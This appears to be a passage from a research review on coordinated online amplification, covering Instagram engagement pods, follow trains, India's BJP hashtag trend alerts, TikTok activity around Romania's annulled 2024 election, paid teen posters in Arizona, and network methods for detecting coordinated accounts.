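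The classifier's mistakes could also produce part of the increase. Suppose a user gets 10 comments on an ordinary post and 100 on a podded one. If one in nine of the posts that the classifier clears went through a pod, her "unpodded" posts average 20 comments, and her organic comments appear to have doubled when they haven't changed. Users who podded more of their posts would have more of these missed posts, so they would show larger increases too. Giving less weight to uncertain posts only reduces the problem, especially since the classifier tends to miss the pods with the most convincing comments.

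Some of the extra comments may also come from fellow members who have got to know the user and now comment without being told to. Those comments would be a real gain, but they would not show that pods win over the wider public. People who gave up soon after joining probably had too few later posts to count, so the 517 may be the ones for whom things went well. Researchers could settle the matter by admitting a random half of the people who want to join a pod and comparing the two halves a few months later, but nobody appears to have done this.

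Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar found a similar pattern among 8,447 members. Average likes per post rose from 502 before joining to 960 afterwards, and comments rose from 21 to 43. The share of posts that members labelled as sponsored rose from 0.6 to 1.7 per cent, so they may also have been earning more. But members in the main sample had submitted an average of only 12 of their roughly 736 posts to these nine pods. Five required comments on each of those 12 posts would come to 60, far too few to add 22 comments to every post. The rest must have come from other sources, such as wider exposure, other pods or the ordinary growth of an account whose owner was working on it.

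Members give mixed reports of pods. Influencers told Digiday that their comments had risen from about two a day to between 40 and 100 on a post, but those who had left pods overwhelmingly said that the pods had hurt them in the end. People who leave are more likely to be disappointed than people who stay, so it is hard to judge the average member's experience from either group's reports.

### Mutual aid or false advertising

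Influencers disagree about whether pods are fair. From September 2017 to January 2018, Cotter followed closed Facebook groups where influencers exchanged advice about Instagram, and she found two broad attitudes. Some believed that the way to succeed was to build real relationships with followers. Others, who favoured pods, thought that an account could simulate popularity well enough to satisfy the algorithm.

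Defenders of pods mostly blamed Instagram. In 2016 the company had begun ordering users' feeds by what it predicted they would care about, and it disclosed little about how the ranking worked. One influencer said that pods were a result of Instagram "slashing the engagement people are used to seeing". Another compared a pod to a nanny because it helped people who could not spend half the day on the app. Cotter objects to the phrase "gaming the system" because it directs attention to the users and away from the company that wrote the rules and keeps them secret.

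In *Influencer Engagement Pods and the Struggle Over Measure in Instagram Platform Labour*, O'Meara places pods in the history of conflict between workers and employers. She interviewed 16 influencers who had used them. They call themselves entrepreneurs, but they depend on Instagram, which decides how to measure their work and can change the measure overnight. She sees pods as a form of resistance, in which people with no individual bargaining power work together to produce the numbers they are judged by. But she finds that pods also express a commitment to Instagram's measures.

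Informal engagement groups look most like mutual aid. In *‘With a little help from my friends’*, Miguel, Clare and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 food influencers in London and Barcelona, whose accounts had between 2,605 and 328,000 followers. Many had full-time jobs and treated food as a hobby. They gave beginners tips, took one another to restaurants, and in one case invited fellow influencers to a wedding. They also had WhatsApp groups where members announced new posts for the others to like and comment on within a set time. Most of these groups had grown out of friendships and did not require members to engage, although the interviewees knew of formal pods too. Even so, one London interviewee said that a member could not ignore other people's pictures and then put her own in the group.

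Miguel and colleagues were not persuaded by the food influencers' argument that tricking the algorithm levelled the playing field against platforms with unfair power. Their interviewees cared a great deal about authenticity, turned down brands they did not like, and worried that a free meal would make a reviewer too kind. Yet they talked openly about arranging comments for one another and saw no conflict, although expecting a favour in return also gives a person a reason to be kind. The researchers propose the term "engagement authenticity" for whether people engaged with a post because they liked it. They also note that the interviewees had volunteered largely for the publicity, so they may have presented themselves flatteringly.

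The comparison with organised labour has a weakness that the interviews do not resolve. Striking workers withhold something their employer needs, but pod members give Instagram more of the engagement it seeks, and the harm falls mainly on other people. Advertisers pay for attention they do not receive. A creator outside the pod loses her place in the feed to someone whose fellow members were obliged to comment, though she may be just as badly off under the same opaque ranking. If she joins a pod in response, she roughly regains her original position but now has to write forty comments a day.

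Some of the influencers in Cotter's groups called pods and similar tactics dishonest, and one wrote that taking a brand's money on the strength of fake engagement was in effect a crime. Cotter observed that cooperation within pods often resembled a business agreement more than friendly support. The largest Telegram pods have more than 10,000 members and use a bot to expel people who fall behind, which makes them hard to describe as mutual aid. The six general cartels excluded people with small followings, who presumably needed the help most.

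The defence is more convincing when the group is a dozen friends who write about food in the same city. They would probably read many of one another's posts anyway, and their followers are likely to share their interests, as in a topic cartel. Their likes still mislead a restaurant that takes them for spontaneous public opinion. But beginners are right to complain about a ranking that never shows their work to anyone, because it doesn't measure public opinion either.

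### Trading follows

Some groups trade follows instead of likes. Members of a follow-back community promise to follow anyone who follows them, and often advertise the promise in a profile or hashtag. In a follow train, a user posts a list of many accounts and asks readers to follow all of them. Readers who do so usually hope to appear on a later list.

A like helps one post, but a follow can bring all of an account's later posts to the follower's feed. In the simulations of manipulated networks, getting ordinary users to follow the controlled accounts did more damage than any other tactic. Mutual follows also increased the weight given to predicted replies in X's code from August 2026.

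If 500 people all follow one another, each gains 499 followers, but their feed fills with posts from 499 people chosen for their willingness to follow back. Many will stop reading, and a follower who never engages does little for a post's ranking. Some of the influencers Cotter observed followed people to attract a follow in return, then unfollowed those who had not followed back or did not engage. This kept the number of accounts they followed low, which they believed improved how both people and the algorithm rated them. Individuals can do this without any agreement, so it is not organised amplification, but a follow-back community has to guard against it.

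In *#TeamFollowBack*, Elmas, Randl and Attia (2024) found 12 follow-back communities from 12 countries. Accounts in these communities were newer than other accounts, engaged more with people, had more followers and followed more accounts. The researchers also built classifiers to find such accounts. Those that used profile details and the network immediately around an account had some success, but high recall was hard to achieve.

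Some of the 12 communities had a clear political agenda. Their members might follow a stranger to get a follow back, to support someone on their own side, or for both reasons. An outsider cannot tell which from a list of followers.

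## Investigations of political groups

Political organisers' messages to their supporters can reveal motives that a list of followers does not. In a few cases, investigators have obtained such messages by joining groups, saving posts before the owners deleted them, or talking to participants. The best evidence comes from India, where researchers read the instructions and then measured what happened.

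### India's trend alerts

Twitter's list of trending topics showed users which hashtags were suddenly popular. Around India's general election of April and May 2019, supporters of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), the Hindu nationalist party of prime minister Narendra Modi, organised to put their own hashtags on the list. For *Trend Alert* (2021), Jakesch, Garimella and colleagues joined 664 pro-BJP WhatsApp groups through public links. They identified themselves as researchers in their WhatsApp profiles, searched the groups for messages about planned hashtags, and found 75 campaigns.

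Each campaign had a "trend alert", a message that gave a hashtag, a date and a time. It linked to a "tweet bank", a Google document that contained, on average, 60 ready-made tweets, many of which praised Modi's government or attacked the rival Congress party. Organisers asked people to change the wording a little, but many didn't, so the researchers could search Twitter for copies. In a collection of about 2.4 million tweets, they found 82,200 that matched a tweet bank.

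In one case, supporters received an alert to promote #ModiMeinHaiDum, a slogan about Modi's strength, at 9 a.m. on 19 March 2019. The first tweet appeared at 7:47, from a user who described himself as a member of the BJP's "IT cell", its social media department. By 9:05, 68 users had posted almost 500 tweets copied from a bank of prewritten tweets. By 9:30, the hashtag had 4,800 tweets and was trending across India, and it stayed on the trending list until 5 p.m. By the end of the day, it had 46,000 tweets, and 416 users had copied from the bank.

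The BJP was involved in directing the campaigns. In 42 of the 75, supporters could post the same tweets through the official Narendra Modi app, which had more than ten million installs. Some WhatsApp administrators also posted to different groups within milliseconds of each other, which suggests automated tools and a common organiser. But WhatsApp identifies members only by phone number, so the researchers could not name the people in charge.

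Most participants seem to have been real supporters. An average of 141 users copied tweets in each campaign, and most of them joined only one or two campaigns. Jakesch and colleagues reason that bots or paid posters would have joined more. They found no offers of payment in the messages, though some alerts contained mild pressure, such as "Your cooperation is expected."

The 3 per cent of participants who joined more than five campaigns posted 21 per cent of the copied tweets. The researchers read the profiles of the 50 users who had joined more than ten campaigns. Sixteen described themselves as IT cell members, six were official accounts of prominent BJP politicians, and 18 others mentioned ties to the BJP or to the RSS, a Hindu nationalist volunteer organisation. Some of these people may have posted as part of their jobs, so the lack of payment offers on WhatsApp does not prove that every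 participant was unpaid.

Of the campaigns' 75 hashtags, 69 reached the nationwide trend list, mostly after collecting about 5,000 tweets within 30 minutes, and they stayed there for about ten hours. News outlets covered 32 of them. The average hashtag ended with 42,400 tweets, of which only about 1,100 were copies from a tweet bank.

#ModiMeinHaiDum took off within minutes of a time that the organisers had announced in advance, which is strong evidence that the alert started it. However, each copied tweet did not necessarily bring in nearly 38 others. Some participants wrote their own tweets or only retweeted, and nobody knows how many of the remaining users joined in because they saw the trend. There is also no comparison with similar hashtags that organisers did not promote.

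The researchers estimated the total number of campaigns by measuring repetition within hashtags. In each of the 75 known campaigns, more than 20 per cent of the original tweets (not retweets) were repeats. Almost none of the hashtags named after India's 50 largest cities passed that threshold. Of all hashtags with at least 500 tweets and at least five known participants, 1,131 passed it and 624 passed a stricter threshold of 35 per cent. The monthly number of these hashtags rose and fell with state and national elections.

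These totals could be too high or too low. A city's name is an easy comparison because people tweet about Mumbai for many reasons. A festival or a cricket victory might produce many identical greetings without any organiser. The method would also miss campaigns run by people unconnected with the known participants. Jakesch and colleagues found similar alerts in Congress party groups but did not analyse them.

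In response, Twitter suspended seven of the core supporters, but by August 2020 the researchers had seen no significant action against participants generally. It had been stricter with people paid to post for Michael Bloomberg. It also shut down an app that the Patriot Journalist Network, a group of conservative activists in the United States, used to coordinate pre-written tweets.

People still disagree about whether trend alerts are legitimate. Jakesch and colleagues, who disclose their own concern about the state of Indian democracy, accept that most occasional participants sincerely supported the BJP. But the organisers chose the subject, the wording and the exact time, and Twitter's list made the result look like a spontaneous public mood. A party rally is planned just as carefully, but people who see one know that a party organised it.

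### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a little-known ultranationalist, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with almost 23 per cent of the vote. About four weeks earlier, polls had put him below 1 per cent. He declared no campaign spending and campaigned mainly on TikTok, which has almost 9 million users in a country of 19 million people. On 6 December the Constitutional Court annulled the result.

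The TikTok campaign involved four overlapping activities with different organisers and different evidence, though much of the argument since then has treated it as a single operation. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) distinguishes fake engagement, undisclosed influencer marketing and gifts sent during livestreams. The fourth activity was that of volunteers who took instructions on Telegram.

| Activity | Who seems to have directed it | Accounts | Payment |
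|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers posted videos and comments | A Telegram channel close to Georgescu's campaign | Mostly real | None established |
| Influencers described an ideal president | An agency working for a rival party, though the final wording is disputed | Real | About €78 per 20,000 followers |
| Influencers supported Georgescu in livestreams | Businessman Bogdan Peșchir, according to prosecutors | Real | Gifts and bank transfers |
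| Fake personas posted comments in bulk | A seller of fake engagement, for an unknown client | Fake | The client paid the seller |

The Telegram channel, Propagator, opened in June 2024. Its owners erased its posts on the day of the annulment, but researchers had saved many of them for DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate preceded by Telegram and TikTok engagement* (2024). The channel supplied supporters with more than 1,800 photos and videos, along with instructions to personalise the material before posting, and directed them to 41 county groups. According to one message, two posts a day on several networks would take no more than 30 minutes. Supporters also praised Georgescu under other candidates' videos, which helped his name appear in TikTok's search suggestions.

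Georgescu's profile page linked to the county groups, and the channel published a video from him for its members, so his campaign was at least close to the organisers. G4 Media found a conversation in which one participant told another that supporters would get money. The same participant also wrote that nobody had ever received any and that they were all volunteers.

The channel had only 1,088 subscribers on election day, according to the Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024). DFRLab reported a peak of almost 8,000, so most of the growth came after Georgescu had won. The county groups may have reached more people. TikTok told the Romanian authorities that 1,183 accounts had used the hashtag #CG11 in all their videos, and that most of these accounts belonged to real people who had posted voluntarily.

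The intelligence service also claimed that a network of 25,000 TikTok accounts had become active two weeks before the vote. Each account had its own IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), and the service interpreted this as a deliberate technique. But 25,000 supporters using their own phones would also mostly have separate addresses, so the evidence fits a crowd of real people at least as well as a hidden network. In a second note, the Romanian Intelligence Service (2024) reported that TikTok had found no technical traces connecting the devices. TikTok did not think the growth was organic and believed that the people behind it were "coordinated volunteers".

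The Romanian authorities disagreed with one another. The Romanian Ministry of Internal Affairs' *Information Note* stated that nobody had identified an artificial amplification campaign on TikTok up to 24 November, and that the surge to hundreds of millions of views came after 25 November. But the ministry saw signs of fake accounts in the comments under influencers' videos.

TikTok told the European Commission in December 2024 that it had neither found nor received any evidence of the 25,000-account network. *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026), a US House Judiciary Committee report that attacks European regulation as censorship, made the statement public. TikTok had reasons to deny missing such a network, and the committee had reasons to publicise the denial. But the intelligence service has not published evidence that would let anyone check its figure of 25,000 accounts.

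TikTok (2024) announced that it had removed a network of 78 fake accounts promoting Georgescu in late November, followed by 4,453 fake accounts operating from Turkey and another 22,764 that it linked to them. The last two groups, 27,217 accounts in total, had about three followers each and mostly posted comments. Somebody had paid a seller of fake engagement to run them, but TikTok did not know who. TikTok found that they mainly promoted AUR, a nationalist party with its own candidate, and Georgescu only "to a smaller extent", so they may not be the 25,000 accounts in the intelligence note.

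About 130 influencers, with some 8 million followers in total, took paid work through FameUp, a Romanian marketing platform. They were real people, but many did not know they were helping Georgescu. Working from a script, they described the qualities of a good president without naming anyone, and commenters then named Georgescu under their videos. When the ministry wrote its note, only 51 still had the videos online. The others had disowned the material once they learned which candidate it had helped.

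The National Liberal Party, one of Georgescu's opponents, appears to have paid for this campaign. The news site Snoop.ro, quoting a source at the tax authority, reported that the agency Kensington Communication had commissioned it for the party. Euronews (2024) reported that the campaign got 2.4 million views and that some of the influencers wrote Georgescu's name in the comments themselves.

Šlerka (2025), in *Step by Step Through Călin Georgescu’s TikTok Campaign Playbook*, explains that the influencers' hashtags differed from those in the agency's original plan. The agency blames changes made on FameUp without its knowledge and has filed a criminal complaint. FameUp denies working for Georgescu. According to VIGINUM's *Manipularea algoritmilor și instrumentalizarea influencerilor* (2025), FameUp named two other organisations, Progresia and Fundament, as its clients. VIGINUM, the French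 body that monitors foreign interference online, found no trace of either.

The House Judiciary Committee uses the Liberal funding to argue that a Romanian party, not Russia, paid for the alleged Russian campaign. This goes too far, because the tax authority's findings concern the FameUp influencers and do not explain the volunteers, the fake accounts or the livestream gifts. But as Šlerka wrote in May 2025, nobody had yet been able to prove the Russian influence that the intelligence service had hinted at.

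The livestream payments are better documented. TikTok confirmed to the authorities that Peșchir had sent $381,000 in virtual gifts in one month to users who promoted Georgescu. Viewers buy these gifts during a livestream, and recipients can convert them into cash. Prosecutors later charged Peșchir with bribing 265 voters and valued the gifts at about $879,000. In one message they cite, he told a man that he didn't want to seem to be buying him, and that the man should go ahead if he sincerely believed in the candidate. A recipient could have been both paid and sincere, like some of Bloomberg's organisers.

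Some estimates of the campaign's reach combine activity from before and after the vote. DFRLab counted 1.4 billion views for twelve campaign hashtags, but it published that figure in December, when Georgescu was international news. His account grew from about 20,000 followers to more than 540,000 during November, which includes the week after his victory. The organisation Alliance4Europe provides a more useful figure, reporting that his videos gained 52 million views in the week beginning 18 November, compared with 98 million from September until then.

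None of these figures separates the volunteers' contribution from that of bots, influencers or ordinary curiosity. DFRLab noticed regular pulses of shares and some videos whose likes rose without a matching rise in views, which suggested automation. But it did not determine whether the surge as a whole was artificial or authentic.

The effect on votes is even less clear. The court annulled the election because irregularities had affected the fairness of the campaign, equality between candidates and the transparency of funding. It did not estimate how many votes TikTok had changed. Šlerka thinks Georgescu succeeded mainly because he united dissatisfied young Romanians and those who had emigrated. The authorities barred Georgescu from the repeat election in May 2025, and Nicușor Dan, the pro-European mayor of Bucharest, won it.

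The European Commission's case against TikTok remains open. It concerns political advertising and the risk of "coordinated inauthentic manipulation or automated exploitation" of the recommendation system, according to SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks*. DSA Observatory's *TikTok and the Romanian elections* reported that the auditor KPMG had declined to give an opinion on how TikTok managed these risks, because it did not know what standard the Commission was applying in the proceedings.

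In September 2026 Nathalie Loiseau, who chairs the European Parliament's committee on protecting democracy, urged the Commission to publish its findings, according to Digi24's *Bruxelles-ul, îndemnat să publice ancheta privind anularea alegerilor* (2026). On 8 October a Commission spokesman said it was still asking TikTok for evidence and could still fine the company, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). In November, Veridica's *Breaking Fake News* reported that the result was still awaited. A decision could clarify whether a platform must limit the influence of coordinated volunteers as well as fake accounts.

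### Teenagers paid to post

In 2020 young people in Arizona posted messages supporting Donald Trump that appeared to be their own opinions. The Washington Post reported in September that Turning Point Action, an affiliate of the conservative youth organisation Turning Point USA, had arranged for teenagers, some of them minors, to be paid to post them. The article, excerpted on Election Law Blog, relied on four people with independent knowledge of the effort. According to KVIA's *Twitter and Facebook shut down accounts*, the platforms had not noticed the participants because they used their own accounts and did not disclose whom they were posting for.

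Facebook then investigated and found fake accounts too. In October it permanently banned Rally Forge, the marketing firm that ran the operation, and removed 200 Facebook accounts, 55 pages and 76 Instagram accounts. Teenagers in the Phoenix area had operated many of them. According to a later Washington Post article on Election Law Blog, the fake accounts supplemented the participants' real ones, and some had cartoon or AI-generated profile pictures. The fake accounts brought the operation under Facebook's rule against coordinated inauthentic behaviour.

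Facebook concluded that Rally Forge had worked for Turning Point USA, but Turning Point USA said the client was Turning Point Action, a legally separate group, according to WHDH's *Facebook bans company it says ran fake accounts for conservative group*. Turning Point Action had paid Rally Forge $221,349 by October that year. The teenagers thought of themselves as working for Turning Point, Anchorage Daily News' *Facebook bans marketing firm running troll farm for pro Trump youth group* (2020) reported.

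Turning Point Action's field director fairly described the work's purpose as replacing political events that the pandemic had prevented. Campaigns have long paid people to knock on doors, but canvassers usually say who sent them. Voters who read these comments had no way of knowing that an organisation was behind them.

It is hard to tell from published figures how many people saw the comments. About 373,000 accounts followed at least one of the removed pages, and around 22,000 followed one of the Instagram accounts. But participants mostly commented on other people's posts, where their audience did not depend on their own follower counts. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Analysis of an October 2020 Facebook Takedown* counted thousands of comments across Facebook, Twitter and Instagram. It also identified a pro-hunting organisation as another Rally Forge client, and noted that hiring an agency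 can let a client deny responsibility if the operation is discovered.

### Harassment and counter-speech in Germany

Reconquista Germanica was a German far-right network that organised on the chat service Discord around the 2017 federal election. Its leaders used military ranks and directed members to harass opponents and promote hashtags that favoured the far-right party Alternative for Germany. Some members used extra accounts under invented names.

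#ichbinhier ("I am here") is a Facebook group that began in 2016. Its moderators point members to news stories with hateful comments underneath. The members reply politely from their own accounts, add the group's hashtag, and like each other's comments so that Facebook will rank them above the hateful ones. Members of both groups were mainly volunteers.

Joshua Garland and colleagues (2022), in *Impact and dynamics of hate and counter speech online*, analysed 180,000 political conversations on German Twitter. They used tweets from Reconquista Germanica to recognise hate speech, and tweets from Reconquista Internet, a group formed to oppose Reconquista Germanica, to recognise counter-speech. They made no causal claims, but found that organised hate speech was associated with changes in the wider discussion, and that counter-speech, especially when organised, might help to reduce hateful language.

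Research on #ichbinhier has looked more at the comments themselves. In *Collective Civic Moderation for Deliberation?* (2021), Dennis Friess, Marc Ziegele and Dominique Heinbach found that members' comments scored higher than other users' comments on measures of quality such as reasoning and respect. This supports the group's description of itself but does not establish how many readers saw a civil comment because members had liked it.

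The two groups differ in how they treat people and how open they are. Readers who recognise the #ichbinhier hashtag can tell that the comments are part of an organised effort, but those who don't may overestimate how many people independently agreed with the top comment. Reconquista Germanica wanted its targets to feel that the public had turned against them.

### Larger collections, less certain identities

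Some investigations cover far more messages but have less information about the people who wrote them. In a 2025 study, Kansaon and colleagues looked for messages that spread unusually fast through WhatsApp groups in Brazil. According to *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*, an online review of recent research, they linked the coordination they found to the attacks of 8 January 2023, when supporters of former president Jair Bolsonaro stormed government buildings in Brasília.

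Speed can show that several phone numbers acted together, but not that a different person held each phone. The researchers in India had the same problem on WhatsApp and partly solved it by following participants to Twitter, where they could read profiles and see how often each user took part. Even there, they inferred from behaviour that most participants were real people, without verifying anyone's identity.

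In July 2026 a group of European public broadcasters published *Manufactured debate* (Wackenreuther, Katzlinger and colleagues, 2026), an investigation of comments on their own Facebook and Instagram accounts. It covered at least 17.5 million comments posted to nine outlets, including Swissinfo, France 24 and Germany's Tagesschau, between April 2025 and March 2026. The investigators found bot-driven hate speech, political campaigns and commercial spam, and more coordinated inauthentic activity about Iran than about any other topic.

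The 17.5 million figure counts every comment examined, whether or not it was manipulated. The investigation is good evidence that organised commenting affects many newsrooms, but it doesn't establish how much of it comes from real users. Comment sections display names, wording and times, so an outsider can spot fifty accounts that post the same sentence, but can't tell whether they belong to fifty exiles who copied it from a campaign's chat or to one person. To find out, investigators would need the chat itself or the platform's records of devices and logins.

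### Which groups get investigated

Known cases over-represent groups that were large, open or careless, or whose members gave them away. The Indian groups published links that anyone could use, people who knew about the Arizona operation talked to a newspaper, and the Digg Patriots' messages leaked. Romanian investigators scrutinised Georgescu's supporters because he had unexpectedly won. A group of thirty colleagues with modest aims that admitted no strangers would probably never attract such attention, and nobody knows how common such groups are.

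Choosing cases by their results also makes organised amplification look more effective than it is. Other Romanian candidates may have lost after running channels like Propagator that nobody archived. TikTok removed small networks of accounts that promoted two losing candidates, Nicolae Ciucă and Mircea Geoană. The Indian study suffers less from this problem because it counts every alert found, including the six that failed. But those alerts came from groups that recruited openly, and a small private group might do worse.

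Platforms' announcements have their own bias, because companies report what their rules let them remove. Facebook could publish exact numbers for Rally Forge because it counted the accounts and pages it had removed. There is no comparable count of people who posted the same talking points from accounts that Facebook left up. Someone who relied on these announcements would conclude that fake accounts carry out most organised amplification.

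Case reports give their strongest evidence on direction and intent. A message that names a hashtag and an hour, followed by a burst of tweets at that hour, shows that someone organised the posting, which public traces alone usually cannot establish. Case reports give much weaker evidence on effects. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior* describes a study of deceptive networks, identified by Meta, that reached 37 million American Facebook users in 2020. Three networks accounted for about 80 per cent of that reach, and most of it came from people outside the networks who reshared their posts. Users who had seen the posts appeared to differ from others in how well they told true statements from false ones, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for users' prior characteristics.

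## Finding groups from public traces

Most researchers who look for organised groups have no leaked chats to read, so they work from public data, such as which accounts shared which posts and when. If some accounts act on the same posts much more often than chance would explain, they may belong to a group. Researchers record these patterns in a coordination network, which links accounts that behave alike, whether or not they follow or reply to each other. This makes the network useful for finding groups whose members talk to each other on another service.

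### The method, step by step

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a recipe that many later studies have followed. Applied to reposts, it goes like this:

1. Choose an action that members of a group are likely to have in common, such as reposting the same posts.
2. Leave out accounts with too little activity to judge, and link each remaining account to the posts it reposted.
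3. Give more weight to posts that few accounts reposted, because a shared taste for an obscure post is more telling than a shared interest in the day's biggest story.
4. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is.
5. Keep only the strongest links between accounts.
6. Extract the clusters. In the simplest version, a cluster is any set of accounts that the remaining links connect, directly or through other accounts.
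7. Read what the accounts in each cluster posted, to check the result and find out what sort of group it is.

Suppose Ana reposted Posts 1 and 2, Ben reposted Posts 1, 2 and 3, and Cara reposted Posts 1, 3 and 4. All three reposted Post 1, so it doesn't help identify which accounts work together.

The usual weighting for step 3 is TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which comes from text search. It multiplies the number of times an account reposted a post by the natural logarithm ln(total accounts / accounts that reposted it). Post 1 gets ln(3/3), which is 0, so it drops out. Posts 2 and 3 get ln(3/2), or 0.405, and Post 4 gets ln(3/1), or 1.099.

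| | Post 1 | Post 2 | Post 3 | Post 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0.405 | – | – |
| Ben | 0 | 0.405 | 0.405 | – |
| Cara | 0 | – | 0.405 | 1.099 |

Step 4 usually uses cosine similarity, the measure that Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar applied to influencers' interests. For each pair of accounts, it multiplies the two weights for each post, adds up the results, and divides the total by the product of the two rows' lengths. A row's length is the square root of the sum of its squared weights, which is 0.405 for Ana, 0.573 for Ben and 1.171 for Cara. Ana and Ben overlap only on Post 2, so their similarity is 0.164 ÷ (0.405 × 0.573), or 0.71. The next table compares the weighted results with those of the same calculation when every repost counts as 1.

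| Pair | Every repost counts as 1 | TF-IDF weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Ben and Cara | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Ana and Cara | 0.41 | 0 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the unweighted version links Ana to Ben and Ben to Cara, which puts all three in one cluster. The weighted version links only Ana and Ben. The weights matter more in a larger collection. Among 10,000 accounts, a post that five accounts reposted gets a weight of 7.6, and one that half reposted gets 0.69.

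Post 4 lowers Cara's similarity to Ben, even though nobody else reposted it, because it makes up most of her record. Similarly, real users who repost a group's links in between football, recipes and family news will look less like their fellow members than accounts that repost only the group's links. The method therefore tends to find dedicated accounts first.

At the other extreme, two strangers who each reposted only one post and happened to pick the same one usually get a perfect similarity of 1. Step 2 sets a minimum activity to prevent this. When Pacheco and colleagues compared reposts, they left out accounts with fewer than ten.

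The cut-off in step 5 is harder to justify. In three of their case studies, Pacheco and colleagues kept the strongest 0.5 or 1 per cent of links. This rule always keeps some links, even if nobody in the data is coordinating. Some later work uses a null model instead. For example, *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026) combines evidence from several kinds of action.

### What the main variants found

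Pacheco and colleagues tried the recipe on five kinds of behaviour on Twitter.

| Behaviour compared | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Using the same username at different times | Accounts that people had looked up on a bot-checking site | 7,879 accounts with usernames in common |
| Posting the same images | The Hong Kong protests | 315 accounts in three clusters, one for the protests and two against |
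| Posting the same sequence of hashtags in a day | The US midterm elections of 2018 | 1,809 accounts over about two months |
| Reposting the same tweets | The White Helmets, a Syrian volunteer organisation | Clusters for and against the organisation |
| Posting in the same half-hours | Cryptocurrencies | Suspected schemes to inflate prices, along with spam and advertising |

The largest hashtag group on one October day had 404 accounts. They had all tweeted through Backfire Trump, an app that sent President Trump a message on its users' behalf whenever someone died from gun violence. Software wrote the posts, but the users probably supported the cause, much as with LibertyBot on Reddit.

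For three of the five behaviours, the researchers could also check how bot-like the accounts were. Coordinated accounts were more likely than others to have high bot scores, but in two of the three cases most of them had human-like scores. Coordinated accounts therefore need not be automated, and a search for bots would have missed most of them in those two cases. A human-like score doesn't establish that an account belongs to a real user, though, because a troll farm employee could be running it.

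The method can also link people who never agreed to coordinate. Pacheco and colleagues note, for example, that share buttons on news sites produce identical messages for everyone who clicks them. Their cryptocurrency data had a related problem, because many of the accounts posting in sync were coordinated but had nothing to do with cryptocurrencies.

Weber and Neumann paid more attention to timing. They divided the data into windows of 15 minutes, an hour, six hours or a day, and linked two accounts only if they acted on the same thing within one window. They reasoned that a group trying to get a post onto a trending list has to act quickly, and that more of the matches are coincidental as the window gets longer. In their Australian election data, a search for accounts boosting the same tweets found 633 accounts with the shortest window and 815 with the longest, but only 100 were in both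 sets. Researchers are still working on how to choose the window, most recently in *Setting the clock* (2026).

In *It Takes a Village to Manipulate the Media*, Giglietto, Righetti and colleagues looked for Facebook accounts that shared the same news story at nearly the same time. They used political stories from the six months before Italy's 2018 general election and the 2019 European election. The method linked two accounts only if they repeatedly shared the same stories near-simultaneously, so two editors who once posted the same headline in the same minute would not be linked.

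The search found several networks. Some of the accounts were openly political, while others presented themselves as entertainment but also shared political news. The data covered only pages, groups and verified public profiles, so the search could detect pages working together but not a few hundred party members sharing a link from their personal profiles.

The team later treated detection as a continuing job. *A workflow to detect, monitor and update lists* (Giglietto, 2023) describes how, for Italy's 2022 election, they started with 435 accounts already known to coordinate, tracked which of their posts did best, and looked for new accounts that spread the same content. This is efficient, but it finds groups connected with those already on the list and misses any that have never worked with them.

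*Coordinated link sharing on Facebook* (2025) argues against relying on timing at all, because it is so easy to change. It looks instead for highly regular patterns in how fast and how often pages share links, and tests this approach on 11.2 million link posts from 16,169 popular pages that had mentioned leading American politicians. This improves on using a fixed number of seconds, but it still analyses pages rather than people.

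All of these methods sort accounts into coordinated and uncoordinated. Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues (2020), in *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election*, treated coordination as a matter of degree. They took 11 million tweets by 1.2 million users from the month before the vote. After removing statistically uninformative links between users, they divided the network into communities. They then raised the minimum similarity slightly, deleted the links that fell below it, and looked for communities again, starting from the previous ones. They repeated this until only the strongest links remained.

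A loose crowd of party supporters might show up as a group only at a low threshold, while thirty people working from a shared list might still show up as one near the highest. A scale like this suits real users better than a yes or no, because people who support the same party always behave somewhat alike. Nizzoli and colleagues also found that coordination and automation were independent, as the earlier case studies had. But the scale doesn't show how much coordination is too much. Nizzoli and colleagues cite a test by Vargas, Emami and Traynor in which earlier network measures could not separate activists and fans from deceptive campaigns.

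### Likes, the missing signal

Groups that trade engagement exchange mainly likes and comments, but researchers have mostly studied shares. In their review of 125 papers, Mannocci and colleagues cite about 30 works that linked accounts through shares and just one that used likes. The main reason is that a repost appears on the user's own page, while a list of everyone who liked a post is hard to obtain.

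Likes are worth manipulating. In April 2022, Jahn, Rendsvig and Stærk-Østergaard bought 100 likes for $3.85 for an off-topic test tweet from an account with almost no followers (*Detecting Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior in Likes on Social Media*, 2023). For people who were logged out or had a new account, the tweet rose to the top of the "Top" feed for #dkpol, the main hashtag for Danish politics, and stayed there for several hours. The test covered a single tweet with no comparison, but it is one of the few direct observations of what a hundred likes can do, and many pods could supply that number.

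Jahn and colleagues then asked whether a platform could find coordinated voters from their votes alone. They simulated agents voting on whether posts were good, with some judging independently and others coordinating. A program grouped agents with similar voting records, threw out the groups it classified as inauthentic, and counted the votes of the rest. This remaining "jury" was right far more often than the whole population, as Condorcet's theorem would predict. The researchers knew which agents were coordinating because they had created them, but nobody knows which real likes are coordinated.

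The real data came from the same hashtag. At the time, Twitter let academics retrieve the 100 most recent people to like a tweet, for up to 75 tweets every 15 minutes. Those limits would have been too tight for a busier hashtag, but they were enough for Danish politics if a program checked repeatedly. For *Towards Detecting Inauthentic Coordination in Twitter Likes Data*, Jahn and Rendsvig (2023) checked for new likes every five minutes for 30 days from late May 2022. They collected likes by 47,714 users on 13,243 tweets, and seem to have caught at least 90 per cent of the likes on 97 per cent of the tweets they checked at the end.

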